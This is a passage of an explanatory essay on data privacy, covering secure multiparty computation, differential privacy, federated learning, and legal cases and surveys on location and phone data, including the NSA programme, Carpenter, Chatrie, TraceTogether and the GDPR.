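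People also reveal personal information when they talk to language models. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model tried to infer 2,166 personal attributes from conversations, and its first guess was right for 76.5% of them. It did better on facts such as age and marital status (80.4%) than on mental health (74.6%), which people tend to describe indirectly. The percentages cover only attributes the model tried to infer, so they don't show how much an average conversation reveals.

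The standard way to make text safe for release is to delete names and other explicit identifiers. *AgentDoxx* (2026) points out that earlier tests of such methods used only models without web search, so the tests are a poor guide to how well the methods protect against the agents people can use now.

Mitchell had in mind institutions that pool their data. In these experiments, whoever ran the search combined the data, and no institution pooled any. Cryptography can protect records that only a hospital or a phone company holds, but not what people have already published.

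### Adding up without showing the numbers

The hospitals in Mitchell's example could pool their results using secure multiparty computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. The simplest version computes a total.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have 40, 25 and 35 patients with a certain disease and want to know the total. They do all their arithmetic modulo 1000, which means they keep only the last three digits, so 1,040 becomes 40.

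1. Each hospital splits its count into three shares. It picks two at random from 0 to 999 and chooses the third so that all three add up to its count modulo 1000.
2. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other hospitals.
3. Each hospital adds up the three shares it now holds and announces only the sum.
4. The hospitals add the three announced sums to get the total.

| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Sum modulo 1000 |
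|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 612 | 145 | 283 | 40 |
| B's count | 300 | 450 | 275 | 25 |
| C's count | 810 | 90 | 135 | 35 |
| Announced sum | 722 | 685 | 693 | 100 |

The method gives the correct total because the hospitals add the same nine numbers in a different order. It hides the counts because any two of a hospital's shares are compatible with every possible count. For example, Hospital A receives 300 from B, but B would have been just as likely to send 300 if it had 900 patients. This secrecy doesn't depend on how fast anyone's computer is. The method requires the hospitals to follow the steps, and it doesn't prevent one of them from entering a false count.

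In the 1980s, cryptographers proved that similar methods can compute any function of the parties' data, including averages, comparisons and statistical models. Multiplication takes much more communication than addition, so complicated analyses can be slow.

The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which works with the city's employers on equal pay, has used a method much like the hospitals'. Employers didn't want to show their payrolls to each other or to the Council, so computer scientists at Boston University built a system that added random numbers to each employer's figures and cancelled them out in the total. In 2017, data from 114 employers on about 167,000 employees showed that women earned 76 cents for every dollar men earned. The technology solved Mitchell's problem in this case, since employers supplied figures they would have been reluctant to hand over openly. But the secrecy also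 means that nobody can look at a suspicious entry to see whether an employer typed monthly salaries instead of annual ones.

However, secure computation hides only what goes in, not what people can work out from the result. If A and B share their counts, they can subtract them from 100 and learn that C has 35 patients. Better cryptography wouldn't help, because they could do the same if an honest outsider had added up the numbers. Repeated questions are worse, because they can reveal one person's diagnosis. If the total rises from 100 to 101 on a day when the hospitals admitted only one new patient, anyone who knows who that was also knows the diagnosis.

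### Noise that hides one patient

Differential privacy addresses this second problem. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proposed it in 2006. As Kondor and colleagues recount, Dwork argued that no release of data can guarantee privacy against everything an outsider might already know. The definition therefore limits how much difference one person's data can make. A randomised method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible results:

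Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect better. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with a patient's record as without it. Suppose someone knows everything about the other patients and thinks there is a 10% chance that a neighbour is among them. The published result can raise that estimate to at most about 15%.

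The usual method for a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls off equally on both sides. One patient changes a count by at most 1, and shifting the distribution by 1 changes the probability density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

At ε = 0.5, the noise has a scale of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.8. The hospitals' total of 100 would be reported as between 94 and 106 about 95% of the time, which is accurate enough for planning beds. The amount of noise doesn't depend on the count, so it hardly affects a count of 10,000 patients but makes a count of 3 useless. Counts for rare diseases and small towns therefore lose the most accuracy relative to their size.

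The protection also weakens with every question, because the values of ε add up. Twenty counts at ε = 0.5 each give a total of 10, and the guarantee then allows a factor of about 22,000. To keep the total at 0.5, the hospitals would have to answer each question at ε = 0.025, which means noise with a standard deviation of about 57. An answer of "100, give or take 57" is useless for most purposes. Better methods can reduce this loss of accuracy when the questions overlap, but no method can answer unlimited questions accurately and still protect everyone.

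Noise doesn't hide C's count either, because A and B can subtract their own counts from the noisy total and still learn that C has roughly 35 patients. The noise does protect patients, since A and B can no longer tell whether any particular person is one of C's patients. But a hospital that wants to hide its size from competitors needs far more noise.

### Training a model across hospitals

Hospitals often want a model that makes predictions, and a few totals aren't enough to train one. In federated learning, a central server sends the same model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own patients and sends back only the changes to the model's internal numbers. The server averages the changes and sends out the improved model, and the cycle repeats.

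Dayan and colleagues (2021), in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, did this with 20 institutions around the world. Their model used chest X-rays, vital signs and laboratory results to predict how much oxygen a patient would need 24 and 72 hours after arriving at the emergency department. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a patient who later needs more help above one who doesn't. The average was above 0.92, which was 16% better than the average for models that each hospital trained alone. The study is good evidence that cooperation helped, especially for hospitals with few patients of their own. It can't show how much accuracy, if any, the hospitals lost by not pooling their files.

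The files stay where they are, but the updates can still leak information about them. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, reconstructed training images almost pixel for pixel from the updates produced by a small batch. Large batches make this harder. The finished model can also reveal whether a particular person was in the training data, because models tend to make more confident predictions about examples they were trained on.

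Mitchell's other proposed protection can fix part of this. If the hospitals hide their updates with random numbers that cancel out, as they did with their counts, the server receives only the combined update in readable form. Differentially private noise can then limit what the finished model reveals about any one patient, though it makes the model somewhat less accurate. Without these additions, federated learning keeps the files at the hospitals but offers no proof of what an outsider can or can't learn.

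### Questions that the proofs leave open

None of this would make Mitchell's phone warning both useful and differentially private. A useful warning depends heavily on one person's diagnosis, which differential privacy does not allow. Suppose a service warns 90% of the people who were near a patient, and its warnings must satisfy differential privacy at ε = 0.5. Someone whose only exposure was to that patient would have a 10% chance of no warning. Without the patient's diagnosis, that chance could be at most 1.65 times as high, or about 16%. The service would therefore have to warn at least 83% of people who had been near nobody infected.

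The value of ε is also a choice. For the population and housing data it published for redrawing electoral districts after the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau set a total ε of 19.61, at which the formal guarantee allows a factor of more than 300 million. The noise probably protected people much better than that worst case suggests, but the Bureau couldn't use mathematics alone to decide how to weigh privacy against accurate figures for small towns.

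The proofs also don't cover what the results are used for. An insurer and a health department could both ask how many patients in one district have a disease. The health department might open a clinic there, while the insurer might raise everybody's premiums, including those of people who have never been to any of the three hospitals. The computation would be equally secure and the noise equally strong in both cases, so somebody has to decide who may ask. In the sharing scheme, each hospital can block a query by withholding its sum, because the others can't work out the total without it, but the patients have no veto.

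## Legal cases and surveys on who may collect and use the data

Mitchell expected unresolved rules to limit the benefits of mining personal data. But in several of the best-known disputes since 2009, a company or government collected the data before courts and legislators argued about who could use it.

### The phone records of most Americans

In June 2013 *The Guardian* revealed, from documents leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), phone companies sent the NSA new records every day. These included the numbers on each call and its date, time and length, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept the records in one database for five years.

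Before an analyst could search the database for a number, one of 22 officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that the number was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve every number in contact with it, the contacts of those numbers, and their contacts in turn. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, the last step would reach a million phones.

The programme began in late 2001 on presidential orders. In 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, approved it under a law that lets the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The court heard only the government's side. Until August 2013, after the leak, no judge had written an opinion explaining why the law allowed the programme. Mitchell's complaint in 2014 that agencies had not let society decide fits this case, since the public could not read the legal argument.

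The Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism measures, concluded by three votes to two that the law did not authorise the programme. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The Board found no sign of deliberate abuse but objected to the collection itself.

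An appeals court ruled against the programme in May 2015, and Congress prohibited bulk collection of call records the following month, according to the ACLU, the civil liberties group that brought the case. Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, notes that a narrower replacement led to only one significant investigation between 2015 and 2019. The NSA suspended the replacement in early 2019 because of compliance problems.

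### Location records and the US Constitution

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A judge should issue one only if there is probable cause and the warrant describes precisely what the police may search. For decades, however, people lost this protection under the "third-party doctrine" for information they shared with a company, such as the phone numbers they dialed.

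In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), prosecutors sought the phone records of Timothy Carpenter, a suspect in a string of robberies the FBI was investigating. They used court orders, which require less evidence than a warrant. Two phone companies supplied 12,898 location points, an average of 101 a day, according to the UNC School of Government's case summary, *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The Supreme Court ruled five to four that obtaining these records was a search. It reasoned that they reveal far more than a list of dialled numbers, and that people don't truly choose to share them because nobody can take part in modern life without a phone.

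The US Supreme Court, in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), extended this protection to much shorter periods. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000. The police had no suspect, but camera footage seemed to show the robber talking on a phone, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant. It required Google to look for every phone within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery. Google's Location History service logged each user's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and more than 500 million people had turned it on.

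Google first gave the police data on 19 users without naming them. The police picked nine, and Google sent data on their movements over two hours, including outside the area. The police then chose three, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, who had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery.

Leaving out the names until the last step gave the nine users little protection. Recording a location every two minutes for two hours produces about 60 points, and de Montjoye and colleagues found that four much less precise points are usually enough to single out one person. Anyone who knew where a user lived could have recognised a trail that ended there.

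On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled by six votes to three that the police had conducted a search. The government argued that two hours of data were too little to count and that Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on. Justice Elena Kagan replied for the majority that even a short record can reveal intimate facts. She gave little weight to his choice, because Google repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on and warned Android users that their devices wouldn't "work correctly" without it.

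The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid, so US law still doesn't settle whether police can draft a lawful geofence warrant at all. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that Chatrie will probably gain nothing, because courts usually admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant. Carpenter's conviction also stood.

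The police had used geofence warrants for years before the ruling. Google received its first in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. According to Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, the company set most of the limits itself. It insisted on warrants when no court had required them, and it objected to 3,000 that judges had signed because it considered them too broad. The police did not pursue the matter in 2,500 of those cases, which suggests that many of the requests were not very important, though some investigators may have found other evidence.

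In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. This design change did more than the ruling to stop geofence searches of Google's data. But many other apps still send users' locations to companies.

### Buying the data instead

Police can avoid the warrant requirement for phone location data by buying the data. Apps collect locations for maps, weather or advertising, and some of these data reach data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal data collected by others. Resch describes in *Surveillance for Sale* how US federal agencies have bought phone location data from brokers for years. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, compared this to police without a warrant paying a landlord for a key to somebody's home.

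My Privacy Blog quotes the FBI's director, Kash Patel, as saying that the bureau buys commercially available information within the law and that it "has led to some valuable intelligence". The blog is anonymous, which makes it a weak source for a quotation. Even if the quotation is accurate, it doesn't include how many people's records the FBI bought or what the bureau learned from them.

In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, announced a settlement with the broker Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which sold location data to government agencies. The FTC alleged that they had sold data revealing visits to places such as clinics and churches without making sure that people had agreed. The settlement banned them from selling sensitive location data, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement, so it restricted private customers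 more than the government.

*Chatrie* doesn't settle whether buying location records is a search. Kagan wrote in one passage that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" the records and in another that they do so when they "acquire" them. An agency that buys records acquires them without demanding them. Its lawyers can argue that it may buy whatever a marketing firm may buy, while a defendant can reply that the records are equally revealing however the police got them. Senate Bill 4082, still pending in August 2026, would limit such purchases. Without it or a new ruling, the police may need a warrant to get two hours of data from one company but be able to buy months of data from another without one.

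### A promise in Singapore

In 2020 Singapore introduced TraceTogether, which recorded contacts through a phone app or a small token. On 8 June 2020 the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, said the data would be used "purely for contact tracing, period". But in May the police had already requested some of the data for a murder investigation. According to MustShareNews, a local news site, the request produced nothing useful, and the police arrested a suspect without it.

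The government disclosed the police's access in January 2021. By then close to 80% of the population was using the system, according to The Vibes' *Singapore admits police can access contact-tracing data* (2021). Balakrishnan said that he had "misspoken" and had not thought of the Criminal Procedure Code, the general law on police powers. The home affairs minister explained in a speech that the code entitled police to obtain data from anyone (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2021).

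The disclosure caused an outcry, and parliament passed a new law in February. According to BNN Bloomberg (2021), it let police use the data only to investigate seven categories of serious crime, including murder, rape and drug trafficking. The law also covered the records of people checking in to shops and other venues. The government would have to return to parliament to add more uses, according to the South China Morning Post. In September 2021, the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs told a member of parliament that the police had not used the data from February to August that year.

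The police made no requests for the data in seven months, which suggests that they had little need for it and that the government had damaged public trust for almost no benefit. The new law was still much better than the promise, because it made clear which uses remained possible. We can't tell from this case whether people would have stayed in a voluntary system, since Singapore made TraceTogether check-ins compulsory at many public places in May 2021.

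### Ownership, use or collection

Months before Mitchell's essay, Pentland (2009), in *Reality Mining of Mobile Communications*, proposed a "new deal on data" based on individual ownership, with three rights taken from English common law. People could possess their data and withdraw all of it, as if from a Swiss bank account. They would control its use, with nothing collected unless they opted in and regular reminders that they could opt out. They could destroy it or pass it to someone else. Pentland also wanted policies that encouraged pooling huge amounts of anonymous data for the common good, because he feared that companies would keep useful data to themselves and that governments would use it without public scrutiny.

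Ownership works better for a diary than for a record of a phone call, which concerns two people who may want different things. Opting in is weak protection if the prompt resembles Google's. Pooling data depends on anonymity, which location data rarely provide. Justice Neil Gorsuch came close to Pentland's idea in *Chatrie*. He agreed with the result but argued that Location History belongs to the user, as private papers do. That would protect people from the police, but it wouldn't by itself give them Pentland's right to control what Google does with the data.

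President Obama's science advisers recommended in 2014 that policy focus more on how organisations use data than on how they collect and analyse it. They argued that ubiquitous collection has large benefits and that limiting it would not be a "broadly applicable or scalable strategy" (quoted in Banking Exchange's *Administration links big data use to privacy*). They also concluded that technical measures alone can't protect privacy, according to a summary by NCVHS (2016), a US advisory committee on health data.

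The best argument for rules on how data is used is that companies can infer sensitive facts they never collected. Horvitz and Mulligan, in *Data, privacy, and the greater good* (2015), cite research that predicted postpartum depression from changes in new mothers' activity and language on Facebook. A company could learn about the illness this way without collecting a medical record. US law bans employers from discriminating on the basis of disability, genetic tests or family medical history, but not on the basis of a predisposition that a program has inferred from other data. A rule against using the prediction in hiring would protect the mother where a rule on medical records would not.

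Horvitz and Mulligan nevertheless wanted to keep limits on collection alongside rules on use. They noted that industry tends to favour rules on use and resist limits on collection. Rules on use are also hard to enforce, because an applicant who never hears back from an employer can't tell which prediction led to the rejection.

The case for limiting collection is strongest where the state can access the data. The NSA had detailed rules on use, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that officials had generally tried to follow them, but the board still concluded that the rules couldn't fully protect people. A journalist's source may stay silent just because a record of the call will exist, and a later government could change the rules while keeping the database. Singapore's police gained access without a new law because ministers had overlooked an existing power.

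None of the three proposals is enough alone. Limits on collection suit records of everybody's calls and movements, which the police are tempted to use and which, in the NSA's case, helped little. For inferences, rules on use are more suitable, because people setting limits on collection can't anticipate everything a program might predict from harmless data.

### The law in Europe and the United States

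European law combines both approaches. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, an organisation needs a legal basis to collect personal data, may collect only what its purpose requires, and generally can't reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. The rules are looser for research, provided safeguards are in place. The regulation doesn't apply to national security, so it would not have stopped a European programme like the NSA's.

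These duties apply only to personal data, which the GDPR defines as information about an identifiable person. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. In November the European Commission proposed adding this principle to the definition. Data could then be personal for a phone company that holds the key to the codes, but not for a laboratory that received the coded records. The change needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

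The proposal would make the kind of research Mitchell wanted easier. However, it depends on which means of identification an organisation is "reasonably likely" to use, and that changes as those means become cheaper. Lermen and colleagues used a language model to identify most of the Hacker News users they tested, for a few dollars each. A recipient that can't identify anyone this year may be able to do so next year with the same files.

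The United States has no equivalent general law for companies. Its federal rules cover particular kinds of data, such as medical records and credit reports, and some states have added their own. Utah generally requires a warrant for geofence data, and California restricts the collection and sharing of locations connected with abortion services, according to Lopez. The rules a company must follow for the same record therefore depend on where its customer lives.

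### What people say and what they do

*Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App* (Exley, Boadu and colleagues, 2026) tracked opinion on a public use of data. The researchers recruited 2,023 smartphone users aged 18 to 79 in England and Wales from a YouGov online panel and surveyed them eight times from October 2020 to December 2021. Participants rated their support for the app from 1, "not at all supportive", to 5, "completely supportive".

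Support fell from 56% in the first survey to 29% in the last, but the proportion who had the app installed stayed at around 50% during its first year. Leaving an app on a phone takes no effort, so people can lose faith in it without removing it. Some participants also probably rated the idea of such an app while others rated the app they had, so the question may have measured two different opinions.

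The fall is partly uncertain because the sample changed. Only 61% of the original participants answered the last survey, and Exley and colleagues had added 1,198 people in July 2021, about a third of whom lived in Wales. But the proportion who were completely supportive had already dropped from 36% to 21% between the first two surveys.

Privacy concerns were the main reason people didn't download the app, while those who removed it often did so because they didn't find it useful. People who distrusted the government's handling of the pandemic were much less likely to support the app. The app collected very little data, so better encryption would probably not have persuaded many of them. But the survey can't show that distrust caused the opposition, since the same people may have disliked both the government and the app for other reasons.

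In a May 2023 Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 US adults, 81% said they were very or somewhat concerned about how companies use the data they collect about people, and 71% said the same about the government. In the same survey, 56% said they frequently agree to privacy policies without reading them.

People may mean what they say about privacy despite the last figure, since refusing a policy usually means giving up the service, and reading it rarely changes what the company does. The figure is poor evidence of what people would choose if they could refuse and keep the service. The 81% is also a poor guide to public policy, because the question didn't mention any benefit, and someone who worries about advertisers might gladly share the same data with a hospital.

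### Did the missing rules hold anyone back?

The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff gives the main criticism of Mitchell's forecast in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She argues that companies, starting with Google, took data about people's behaviour without waiting for permission, treated it as a free raw material, and sold predictions made from it to advertisers and other businesses. One of her examples is Google's Street View cars, which photographed streets and also picked up data from unencrypted home Wi-Fi networks until regulators began asking questions in 2010. Unresolved rules help such a company because, as she describes it, the company takes the data first and makes small concessions if anyone objects, by which time people have got used to the service.

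The cases largely support her on this point. The NSA collected phone records for more than eleven years before the public knew. Google recorded the movements of hundreds of millions of people, and brokers sold similar data while Congress debated. Rules or public pressure sometimes restrained them, but only after they had collected the data.

Mitchell's defenders can reply that he was writing about shared public uses, some of which did stall. In 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched an app that scanned tweets for signs of a mental health crisis and alerted the writer's followers. Horvitz and Mulligan recount that critics feared it would direct bullies to vulnerable people. The charity closed the app after a public outcry drew regulators' attention. The closure shows that a privacy dispute can stop a public use. Nobody had measured whether the alerts prevented any suicides, so the case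 doesn't show that stopping them led to any deaths.

A larger example is care.data, an English plan to copy family doctors' records into a central database for research and planning. The health service paused it in February 2014 and abandoned it in 2016, after more than a million people had opted out. Mitchell's forecast was right about this kind of project, because a health service can't easily ignore patients who object.

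But care.data also shows how commercial use can damage public projects. Days after the health service announced the pause, a newspaper reported that an official body had earlier sold hospital records to a society of insurance actuaries. Many patients who might have helped medical researchers did not want to help insurers set prices. A clear law against such sales, passed before the health service asked for the records, would have removed one of their reasons to refuse.
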